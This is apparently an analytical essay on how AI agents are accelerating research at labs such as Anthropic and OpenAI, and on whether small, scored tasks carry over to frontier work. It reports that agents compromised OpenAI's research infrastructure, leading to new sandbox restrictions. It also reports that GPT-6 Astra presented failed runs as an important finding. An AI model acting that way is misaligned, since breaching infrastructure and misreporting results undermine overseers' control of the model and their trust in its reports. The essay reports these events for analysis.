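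Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing the continued fast pace mostly to AI. Readers therefore have some public evidence for the estimate of 1.9 but have to take the 80% largely on trust.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be, using a model much like Redwood Research's. Better methods are only one source of progress, so Cotra assumes that they must improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra gives labor and experimental computing power equal weight in finding those methods, so labor must have sped up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate for today to 10 times.

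Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, and Cotra finds the agreement with the calculation surprisingly good, but it is weak support. When 130 employees reported a median speedup of 4 times in March, Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and Redwood Research asked the company to publish the question's wording and how long people had spent on it. The calculation is also sensitive to the relative importance of labor and computing power. Varying this within Redwood's plausible range moves the required speedup from about 4 to about 21 times. OpenAI's researchers, with their hypothetical trade, implied a speedup of less than 2 times, so people's impressions of their own speed vary too much to settle the matter.

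The company's public statements have also been more cautious than its private ones. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but still called a speedup above two "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

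We can't tell much from this about how Anthropic organizes its work, because METR measured how quickly the models improved. That rate could double because researchers reorganized their projects or because each of them got a much better assistant.

### Adoption or redesign?

Factory owners who switched to electricity began redesigning their factories only when they moved the machines. The equivalent in a lab would be changing who does which tasks, how people approve the results, or how the code fits together, because agents now do much of the work.

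Coey's *On Jaggedness* gives a reason to expect such changes. Existing jobs were shaped by the economics of a world without AI, and Coey argues that employers may have large incentives to make them "less messy and more decomposable" until AI's worst performance is better than a human's. Coey treats a job as a chain of tasks in which one failure spoils the result, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each task. At OpenAI's success rates, an agent that had to both monitor a training run (79%) and write serving code (25%) would succeed at both unaided only about 20% of the time, if the two were independent. If a person took over the serving code, the agent would succeed at its remaining task 79% of the time.

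Anthropic has changed how it reviews code. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. The company expects that once Claude's code is as good as its engineers' code, they will stop writing code and only review it. It warns that human review will then limit the pace of work if it can't keep up. According to the technology news site The Decoder, human code review has already become the bottleneck.

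Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, if it had reviewed every change. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so each one caught would have been a gain. But missing two-thirds of them is a poor record for a check that might one day replace human review. The reviewer may also overlook the same problems as the author of the code, because both are Claude.

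Roles have changed as well. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. In an Anthropic example described by The Rundown AI, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then requests an engineer's approval to deploy it. The engineer now only gives approval but is still responsible for the repair, and so needs to understand what Claude did.

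Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026. One team stopped holding them and now spends the time improving its systems. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. In this small but real reorganization, agents took over help that teams had given each other and freed people for other work, though some staff at Anthropic miss the contact that came with such help.

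Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. No manager would have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes should not be counted as four years of labor saved.

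Some of the best-documented changes at OpenAI were instead meant to contain the agents. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that provides sealed-off software environments for training. It later restored the service with significant new restrictions. Reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams changed their workflows to fit the restrictions.

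In August, OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers can evidently rearrange their experiments within days when they have to. Staff contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% from January to September, and the absolute increase was larger than in any other research area OpenAI tracked. The company attributes the rise to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the July incident.

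Code built for agents is harder to find in research than in ordinary software. OpenAI's February 2026 post on "harness engineering" describes a software product that three engineers, later seven, built from an empty repository under a rule that people would write none of the code. Instead, the engineers put the project's documentation in the repository, where agents could find it, and set up automatic checks that rejected code with the wrong structure. The agents copied bad patterns along with good ones, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the code.

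This is a redesign, with the same division of labor that Carlini used for the C compiler. But the team was building a software product from scratch. A research group has years of existing code, and it often can't write an automated check for the structure it wants because it is still working out what that structure should be.

OpenAI's September report gives no figures on team sizes, how often teams share evaluators, or how much research code people have rewritten to suit agents. Those figures would be better evidence of redesign than hours or dollars, which can rise just because someone leaves more agents running overnight. Anthropic's three proposed measurements cover the work that AI leads, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power, and only the first comes close to measuring how research is organized. If Anthropic has found a much better way to organize agents, it has a commercial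 reason to keep the method secret, since it could speed up a competitor. The company plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access to its internal processes, so they may see changes that the published figures miss.

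## Do results from small, checked tasks carry over to frontier research?

Agents get their best research results on tasks that are small and easy to repeat, and that a program can easily score. These results could fail to carry over to frontier research in two ways. A method that works on a small model may not work on a large one, and an agent that does well on a task someone else has defined may do badly when it has to define the task itself. The evidence that methods carry over to larger models is fairly good for ordinary improvements but weaker for the most important ones. Agents do much worse on open questions than on specified ones, although there have been few experiments and most used models that the labs have since replaced.

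### From small models to large ones

Anthropic's weak-to-strong project is a useful test because the researchers tried the agents' winning method outside the setting where it was developed. Working with small open models, the agents had closed 97% of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model. In Anthropic's own account, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that the method closed 94% of the gap on new math problems but only 47% on new coding problems. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system, it made no statistically significant difference.

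The drop between math and coding happened without any change in scale, so model size may not be the only reason for the disappointing result on Sonnet 4. The agents may have fitted their method to the models and data that determined their score. Testing the human researchers' method on Sonnet 4 too would be fairer, since it might also have failed.

The agents' 97% against the people's 23% also doesn't measure skill per hour, because the agents used 800 hours, while two people working for a week put in perhaps 80. At about $22.50 an hour, a lab would still gladly pay for ten times as many hours.

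Autoresearch, a project by the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, had more success with a larger model. An agent changes the code that trains a model, tests the effect, and undoes the change if it didn't help (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*). Each training run lasts five minutes, so the agent can try about twelve changes an hour. In March 2026 Karpathy reported that an agent had spent about two days on a 12-layer model and found roughly 20 changes that lowered the loss. All of them also helped a 24-layer model. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%.

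This is good evidence that small gains can carry over to a modestly larger model. But that model was still tiny by frontier standards, and Muon had also passed tests at this scale long before its attention logits exploded. The individual gains were small, averaging about 0.6% each. A lab could not afford to confirm such gains one at a time on an expensive run, so it would have to accept or reject them together.

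The company Prime Intellect ran a much larger automated search on the NanoGPT speedrun. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several experiments in which agents beat experts on automatically scored tasks. In Yang's experiments, by contrast, training with the best idea was still more than nine times slower than the human record.

Outside evaluators rely on the speedrun too. METR (2026) used a constrained "budget" version to test Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. METR (2026) also judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on verifiable tasks, based mainly on the same speedrun and information from Anthropic. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. This caution is reasonable, because an entry can win the speedrun even if it works only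 at 124 million parameters and doesn't help larger models.

### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that scale matters a great deal for improvements in training algorithms. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from that period on small models, the combined gain was less than 10-fold. Other innovations, which they assessed only from the literature, added less than another factor of 10, leaving most of the progress unexplained.

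They found much of the rest by training models at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design for processing text, grew as they used more computation. With this effect included, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain. The gains from many of the other innovations depended little on scale. A lab that tested only small models would therefore have judged many innovations about right but badly underestimated the one that contributed most.

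The loss curve that Microsoft fits to its scaling ladder, L = A·C^(−α) + E, shows how this can happen. Suppose that an old method has constants A₁ and α₁, a new one has A₂ and α₂, and both have the same floor E. Setting their losses equal gives the new method's efficiency gain when it uses computation C:

G(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) · C^(α₂/α₁ − 1).

If α₁ and α₂ are equal, C drops out and a small test gives the right answer for every size. Otherwise the gain grows or shrinks steadily with scale. Suppose α₁ is 0.05 and α₂ is 0.06, and the new method has a gain of 0.8 in a small test, which makes it look worse than the old one. With a million times as much computation, its gain would be about 13. If α₂ were 0.045 instead, a method with a promising gain of 1.3 in the small test would fall to about 0.33 after the same increase, so it would need about three times as much computation as the old method.

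An automatic check that uses one small model would get both cases wrong. A better agent would not fix this, because the check would still reject the better method. Testing at several sizes helps. In the first case, the gain would rise from 0.8 to 2.0 with 100 times the computation, so a program comparing the two results would detect the trend.

But testing each idea at several sizes takes much more computation. If each size uses ten times as much as the one before, testing at three sizes uses 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 times as much as testing only at the smallest. The computation for 1,000 small experiments is then enough for only nine experiments at all three sizes, which removes much of the advantage of having agents that can try a thousand ideas.

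Small errors also grow when a lab projects the trend further. Suppose a lab measures a gain at two scales, the second using 100 times the computation of the first, and the first measurement is 5% too low and the second 5% too high. A projection to 10,000 times the second scale's computation would then overstate the gain by about 28%. That error doesn't matter for an improvement as large as the Transformer, but it is far larger than the gain from most small changes. A lab also can't foresee a problem like Moonshot's exploding logits from a smooth curve.

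### What a speedup measures

A large speedup on a small task can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic warns against reading its 52-fold speedup of training code as a real training speedup. The possible gain depends on how efficient the code already is. Code that uses 1% of a chip's capacity could run at most 100 times faster, while code that uses 40% could run at most 2.5 times faster. Frontier labs have usually spent years making their main training code efficient, so it has less room for improvement.

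The rise from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year is more informative than the multiple itself, because it shows that Claude became much better at this kind of work, whether or not anyone uses the resulting code.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that is closer to how people use agents. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). Each participant had eight hours of active work. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

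This figure is smaller than Anthropic's, but the two measure different things. Anthropic measured how fast the finished program ran, while METR measured how quickly people got a program to a given speed. METR also compared a new agent with an older one that was already useful. Its figure is more relevant to a lab estimating how much a new model will help its researchers. But the pilot also used a task with a fixed goal and a clear score, so it can't show how much faster the participants would have found a goal worth pursuing.

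### What carries over from one task to the next

Human researchers become more useful partly because they remember what happened in earlier projects. Qin and colleagues tested whether this is also true of agents by giving five of them sequences of three to five related machine-learning tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each. They compared keeping an agent's conversation and files throughout the sequence with starting it afresh on every task. The agents could not see their scores on the hidden test data, so they couldn't tune their answers to it.

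Keeping the earlier work helped every agent find good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with a history led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, their average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. In a separate test, notes from relevant tasks changed how agents began but did not consistently improve their final results.

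Qin and colleagues conclude that keeping experience and using it well are separate abilities. Alternatively, 30 minutes may have been enough for a new agent to find nearly everything worth finding. If so, experience might matter more in frontier research, where one experiment can take weeks and a lab may have time for only a few. A large lead a quarter of the way through is very useful if the money runs out then.

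In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) gave Claude the partly open-ended goal of training a simulated four-legged robot to walk over rough ground. A person provided broad instructions, such as which two training methods to tune, and Claude chose and ran more than 70 experiments. Claude also traced the simulator's repeated freezes to a likely cause, terrain with boxes and stair-like shapes, and experiments ran much more reliably once it switched to smoother ground.

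By the eighth of fourteen rounds of experiments, the robot's average reward had risen from around 7 to 116.3. This exaggerates the improvement, because Claude had added terms to the reward and removed some of the hardest obstacles. A better measure is the error in following a commanded speed, which fell to 0.263 in the best run, and repeat runs gave the same result. Claude's diagnosis was still good, and a person might have made the same changes. But a program that tracks the average reward cannot judge whether results from a robot that never trained on stairs still answer the original question, so someone has to make that decision.

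### Six days on an open question

In what they call a "shadow evaluation", Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The questions came with no score to improve, and the papers were not public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Those researchers wrote out the question from their own paper without suggesting an approach, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

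One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tables of data predicts. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for model fees, and computing time for experiments. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the other paper a 1.

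The agents handled the engineering. They repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for matters such as a bug in the agent software and a request for clearer writing. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The literature reviews also impressed the authors, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own.

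The agents tested those hypotheses poorly. They tried their most ambitious idea first, on small or artificial data, then rejected it and moved on to a less ambitious one. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent concluded from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed, which one author, Viet Nguyen, called a "huge leap". This error is the opposite of a false pass, in that a weak test rejects an idea that may be good. In a lab it could do just as much harm, and it would be harder to notice, since nobody goes back to a discarded idea to see what it would have achieved.

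Lack of resources does not explain these decisions. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, though they could see how much remained and their instructions encouraged them to use it. Across fifteen rounds of revision, a second agent acting as reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded to its criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of reconsidering their data or methods.

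The AI reviews mentioned many of the problems that the authors later considered most serious, but listed them among many minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case labs could use the judgments to train better research agents. However, both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One of the outside AI reviewing tools did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

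Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) and different agent software (Codex), and saw nearly all the same failures. The grading is open to more doubt, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approach to the question. But bias can't explain why both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. The agents also produced a few minor findings that interested Kirgis and colleagues. One was that training a model to imitate only the style of harmful answers did not cause the broader bad behavior that training on harmful answers can cause.

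Conference papers don't quite match what AI labs need, because reviewers value originality, while a lab may be happy with an old idea that makes its next model better. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified scores. If it depends mostly on improving scores, as the decomposition view holds, these failures matter less than they seem to. But agents that give up on good ideas too early would be a problem either way.

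### Choosing the next step

A full project takes too long to repeat hundreds of times, so Anthropic tested one decision at a time, with Claude as the judge. When a researcher had gone off course, the judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the older Opus 4.5. When the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

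These figures don't measure what would happen if researchers simply followed the model, because researchers don't know in advance which of their choices will turn out badly.

If each suggestion better than the researcher's choice counts as a gain of one and every other suggestion as a loss of one, following Mythos Preview would gain an average of 0.28 when the researcher chose badly (0.64 − 0.36) and lose about 0.60 when the researcher chose well (0.80 − 0.20). Always following it would produce a net gain only if more than about 68% of the researcher's choices were bad. This estimate is rough because it treats all mistakes as equally serious and counts ties as losses. The judge could also see how the session ended, which makes a researcher's successful choice look more obviously right than it did at the time.

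The models may still be useful for such decisions. A researcher who is stuck is probably at a bad moment and should ask for a suggestion, but there is much less reason to take one when the work is going well.

### Work that people have to judge

METR (2026) noticed a similar weakness when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In a benchmark task, someone has already made these decisions before the agent starts.

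In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR researchers then scored. They judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

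The same article reports that METR considers newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still not be worth using. The improvement is probably the more important finding, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

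In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to a person. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if an employee had submitted it.

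Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The code had run as written, so a check for only completed code and a finished report could have passed the result.

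In November Epoch repeated the test with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, although those two had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. However, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models master them, the average score will understate how much of the work models have taken over.

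Data from inside the labs also show a gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, using company data and METR's benchmark. He found that the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios may be too high, because Naam converted models' scores on a broader index into task lengths instead of using direct results from METR's tasks. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

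This pattern affects claims about the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers and labs can use those checks in training. It cautions that capabilities may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work.

### Which failures are likely to last?

Many of the failures look like limits of current models, because the agents had what they needed to avoid them. The agents in the shadow evaluations knew the page limit and how much money they had left. GPT-6 Astra could have checked why so many runs returned nothing. A competent person would usually avoid these mistakes, and newer models probably will too, given how quickly models have improved on related tasks.

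Ordinary software can already prevent some of these failures. A program can count pages or reject an experiment in which too many runs return no answer. But such rules are easy to weaken. Kirgis and colleagues required 48 hours of exploration before an agent could start writing, but let a second agent waive the requirement if it thought the agent had explored enough. A strict rule would have kept the agents exploring for longer, though it could not have made them test their best ideas properly.

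Failures of scale are different because the missing information does not exist until someone runs a larger experiment. A more capable agent might predict more of what will happen, or design a small experiment that exposes the problem, but it still could not confirm the prediction without more computation. Human researchers have the same difficulty.

Poor judgment about open questions is harder to classify. It stems partly from the task, since no program can quickly score a choice of research direction and its value may take months to become clear. Labs therefore also get less feedback for training, so progress may be slower than it has been in coding. But people learn to make these choices without an automatic score, and the models' suggestions have improved, so the lack of a score does not rule out agents learning to make them too.

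## Would reorganizing make the decomposition view true?

Agents do much better on tasks that come with a score than on open questions, so a lab can raise its agents' success rate without improving the agents by giving them more scored tasks. If every lab did this, nearly all visible research would consist of small, checkable units, and the decomposition view would look correct. This would not show that the view is correct, because a belief about how people work can change how they work.

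### Beliefs that bring about their own truth

The sociologist Robert Merton named this problem in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined such a prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumor spreads that it is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Anyone who spread the rumor can then point to the failure as proof, which Merton called a "reign of error".

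Robert Merton thought that self-fulfilling prophecies occur only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. The decomposition view concerns both facts that belief can change and facts that it can't. People decide how a lab divides its work, so a lab that believes research consists of units can organize its work that way. But whether attention logits explode in a model with 100 billion parameters is more like the comet's orbit, and the belief won't prevent problems that appear only when the parts are combined.

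Merton's main real case was the exclusion of Black workers from American labor unions. White members justified it by saying that Black workers were strikebreakers. But workers shut out of the unions, and of many other jobs, often had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, and not the reverse, Merton pointed to industries where unions had stopped acting on their belief about Black workers and admitted them. Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from those industries.

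Merton also mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", in which people's response to a prediction makes it fail. This could happen here too. OpenAI expects that as automation advances, the tasks hardest to automate will take up a larger share of researchers' effort. Suppose 40 of every 100 hours go to work that agents can split up and do 50 times faster. That work would then take less than an hour, and the other 60 hours would make up 99% of the total. The decomposition view would become less true of the work left to people, even as it became truer of the agents' work.

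### Three ways to reach 68%

Suppose agents succeed at 80% of splittable tasks and 20% of all others. If w is the share of tasks that are splittable, the overall success rate is

S = 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w).

When 40% of tasks are splittable, S is 44%. When 80% are, S is 68%, even though the agents are no better.

A lab could get from 44% to 68% in at least three ways. It could recast 40 of its 60 difficult tasks as splittable ones that lead to the same discoveries. It could replace those 40 tasks with different ones that are splittable. Or it could keep working as before and change only the measurements, for example by leaving out tasks whose outcome is unclear. If it leaves out 50 of the 60 difficult tasks, and the agents succeeded at the usual one in five of those 50, then they succeeded at 34 of the 50 tasks that remain, which is also 68%.

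| | Splittable tasks | Other tasks | Reported success | Questions abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 60 | 44% | – |
| Recasting | 80 | 20 | 68% | 0 |
| Dropping | 80 | 20 | 68% | 40 |
| Remeasuring | 40 | 60 (50 not counted) | 68% | 0 |

When a lab drops the work, its agents' success rate goes up, but they also solve only four difficult problems, down from 12.

Only recasting supports the decomposition view as a claim about what progress requires. Even then, the belief would not have made the claim true in Merton's sense, because if units can lead to the same discoveries, they could have done so before anyone tried. The belief only gave people a reason to find out. Dropping is closer to the bank run, because it makes the view true of what the lab does, though the view remains false, or at least untested, about what the lab needs. Remeasuring doesn't make it true in either sense.

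Real labs will do some of each. Anthropic's weak-to-strong project was a serious attempt at recasting, but the winning method did not help a production model, so the recast task was probably not equivalent to the original question.

### How much of the labs' progress could be a change of mix?

OpenAI's reported success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October, while the mix of tasks also changed. In the example above, the share of splittable tasks would have had to rise from 5% to 43% for the change in mix alone to explain this. That would be a very large change in seven months, though not impossible at a company whose researchers had only recently started using agents heavily.

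OpenAI's separate estimates by type of work, which EconoTimes reported, give another reason to doubt that the mix explains everything. They range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that serves finished models. If these were the easiest and hardest types, no mix of types could produce March's 23%, so agents must have improved at something. This is weak evidence at best, because other types may be harder and the estimates may include tasks of other lengths.

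A lab with the full records could do better. Demographers have long separated changes in a population's makeup from changes within its groups, using a method usually credited to Evelyn Kitagawa. If wᵢ is the share of tasks of type i and rᵢ is the success rate on them, the change in overall success is exactly

ΔS = Σ Δwᵢ·r̄ᵢ + Σ w̄ᵢ·Δrᵢ,

where a bar means the average of the earlier and later values. The first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the effect of success rates within each type. Suppose the splittable share rises from 40% to 60%, while success rises from 80% to 85% on splittable tasks and from 20% to 30% on others. Overall success goes from 44% to 63%. Of those 19 points, 11.5 come from the mix and 7.5 from higher success rates.

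With this method, agents can appear to have improved when researchers have only learned to pick the easier tasks within each type, because that also raises the success rate. Dividing tasks into finer types reduces this problem but leaves fewer tasks in each.

Some remeasuring can happen unintentionally. One of OpenAI's September charts of success rates excluded uncertain outcomes and any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These exclusions are sensible precautions against noise, but they remove unusual work more often than routine work. The larger gap is that such data cover only tasks that somebody delegated, so they leave out questions that researchers decided not to ask.

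### The gap as an incentive

The temptation to shift toward splittable tasks depends on how much better agents are at them than at other tasks. In the example, moving ten percentage points of the mix from other tasks to splittable ones raises overall success by six points. If agents improved to 95% on splittable tasks and only 25% on the rest, the same move would add seven. Agents that improve at both kinds of task can therefore strengthen the temptation to change the mix, if they improve more at splittable ones.

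In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Most evaluations of progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, use verifiable tasks. If the gap is growing, forecasts based on those tasks will increasingly overstate how close AI is to doing the whole job of AI research. The three are starting a research organization, STABL, which plans to run open-ended evaluations regularly as models improve.

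Kapoor and Narayanan's first evidence is the shadow evaluations, which they helped run, so the results don't independently support their argument. The results show a wide gap between engineering and open-ended research, but two papers can't establish that the gap is growing. METR's finding that models have improved at designing evaluations is evidence against this, or at least shows that models are improving at open-ended work too.

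A task can be verifiable without being splittable. A program can check a long mathematical proof even if nobody knows how to divide the search for it. The Rundown AI reports that in October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. If agents can do large, difficult pieces of AI research that have a clear test at the end, labs may automate a great deal of research even if the decomposition view is false. Labs would then face pressure to choose questions with checkable answers, whatever their size.

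### Fields that reorganized around a score

Speech recognition went through a similar change in the 1980s. US government support for machine translation had collapsed after a critical 1966 report by a committee under John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs. Pierce later attacked speech recognition too, complaining among other things that researchers made impressive claims without showing steady progress. According to the linguist Mark Liberman, Charles Wayne, a manager at the US defense research agency DARPA, restarted funding by insisting that results be scored automatically.

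Liberman calls this the common task method. Competing teams get the same training data and the same task, and a neutral referee scores their systems on test data that they have not seen. In speech recognition, the usual score is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I)/N,

where S, D and I count the words that the system substitutes, deletes and inserts, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript.

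The method let funders see whether they were getting anything for their money, and it let researchers find out quickly whose ideas worked. Error rates fell steadily, and the shared tasks moved from sentences read aloud, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, to ordinary telephone conversations. Liberman's account resembles the decomposition view, because most of the progress came from many small improvements. The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), argues that machine learning's successes have come essentially in fields that used this method systematically. But fields with a natural score may also have been easier to begin with.

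The drawbacks were harder to see. The word error rate treats every word as equally important, so missing "not" counts the same as missing "the". It also favors methods that people have had years to tune. In a provocatively titled 1996 paper, *Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates*, Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan argued that almost any sufficiently new approach would do worse at first. A field that rewarded only lower error rates would therefore discourage the ideas it needed to solve its remaining problems.

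Bourlard and Morgan had been combining neural networks with the standard statistical models. Larger versions of that combination took over the field around 2012 by lowering error rates on the shared tests. This history supports both sides. Scores on those tests probably kept some researchers away from neural networks for years, but they also made the networks' eventual success hard to ignore. That success also depended on a few groups continuing to work on the idea until computers were fast enough.

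*The Hardware Lottery*, a 2020 essay by computer scientist Sara Hooker, is about that last condition. Hooker uses the term for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main ideas behind deep neural networks existed decades before graphics processors, originally developed for video games, made the networks practical. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team did comparable work with a few graphics processors.

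The field gained a great deal by concentrating on methods that suit these chips, and chip designers then improved the chips for those methods. Hooker worries that ideas needing a different kind of computation now look worse than they are. For example, capsule networks, a proposed alternative to the usual networks for recognizing images, rely on operations that run slowly on standard chips. They may be a poor idea anyway, but a slow test can't show whether the problem is the idea or the lack of hardware support.

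Agents could create a similar lottery. In a week, they may make hundreds of attempts at an idea that a program can test in a five-minute training run, and they will work out its best settings. They may never try an idea that needs a month of thought before the first useful experiment. After a year, the first idea will have better results, partly because it got more work.

A score that comes from outside can change what it measures. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, studied how US law schools responded to the annual ranking by *U.S. News & World Report*. The paper uses "reactivity" to mean that people change their behavior because it is being measured, and it names self-fulfilling prophecy as one way this happens. Reputation surveys made up 40% of a school's score, but few people know much about dozens of law schools, so respondents could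 draw on earlier rankings. A school that ranked low for an arbitrary reason could then get a worse reputation and weaker applicants, and in time deserve its low rank.

Applicants gained a simple way to compare schools, and the schools had to pay more attention to whether their graduates found jobs. But many schools also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores, which is a form of dropping. Some schools admitted students with lower scores to part-time programs, which the ranking did not count at the time. This changed the measurement but little else. A dean looking only at the school's median test score could not have distinguished these responses from better teaching or recruitment.

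None of these fields chose its methods with AI agents in mind, and an AI lab has one advantage over all of them because it eventually trains a large model and learns whether the model works. But a large run tests only the ideas that went into it, so the lab doesn't learn whether the ideas it never tried were good.

### Would competition correct the mistake?

The strongest reason not to worry is that frontier labs compete. A lab that stopped doing important work would make worse models than a rival that continued, and would lose customers and staff. Customers try the models and outside organizations compare them, so the lab's own assessment doesn't decide how good they are. On this argument, if all the labs give up some kind of research and their models keep improving quickly, that research was probably less important than its defenders thought.

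This reply is strong for work that pays off soon. For example, if dropping a kind of debugging made training runs crash, a lab would notice within days. The reply is weaker for work that pays off rarely and unpredictably.

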